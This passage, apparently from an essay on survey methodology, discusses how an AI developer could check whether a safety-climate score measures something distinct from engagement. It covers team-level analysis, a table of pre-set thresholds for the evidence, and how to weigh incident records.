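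Teams are also closer to what the survey is meant to measure, because the decision to wait for a test result usually involves a particular team and its manager. Zohar and Luria (2005) distinguish the climate of a whole organization from the climates of its subunits. They note that earlier researchers had studied the two levels separately, and they examine how the levels relate. This relationship is useful for a developer to study too, because a team might put safety first while believing that the company doesn't.

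Comparing teams within a company hides whatever they have in common. A company-wide halo, such as a reputation for being the responsible developer, raises every team's score and so disappears from the comparison, just as uniform enthusiasm does. A company-wide weakness, such as a chief executive who overrules safety objections, disappears too. If several developers ran the same survey, analysts could check whether the pattern among teams was the same at each company, but they still couldn't rank the companies.

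### Results for and against

Before the survey, the company should write down which results would change its mind, because almost any correlation can be made to sound acceptable afterwards. The thresholds in the table are judgment calls.

| Test | Would count for a distinct safety score | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the safety and engagement factors (50 whole-form teams) | Upper limit below 0.80, with a normal spread of enthusiasm | Upper limit of 0.90 or more |
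| Safety-specific share of the score | Around half | A fifth or less |
| Correlation between team scores from split halves, corrected for noise | Around 0.40 | Close to 1 |
| Marker scale | Hardly related to the safety score | Related to the safety score about as strongly as engagement is |
| Records of unclear tests | Safety predicts them better than engagement does | Safety adds almost nothing, in a sample of several hundred teams |

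A three-factor model that beats a one-factor model is missing from the table because it would happen in nearly any survey of this size.

If the tests disagree, the records should carry the most weight. The two scores might overlap heavily while the safety score predicts how teams handle unclear results much better than the engagement score does. That would fit a company where good managers produce both safety culture and engagement, and it would not be a reason to change the safety score. It would be worse if the two scores had a low correlation but the safety score had no link to the records, even though the survey would appear to separate them better.
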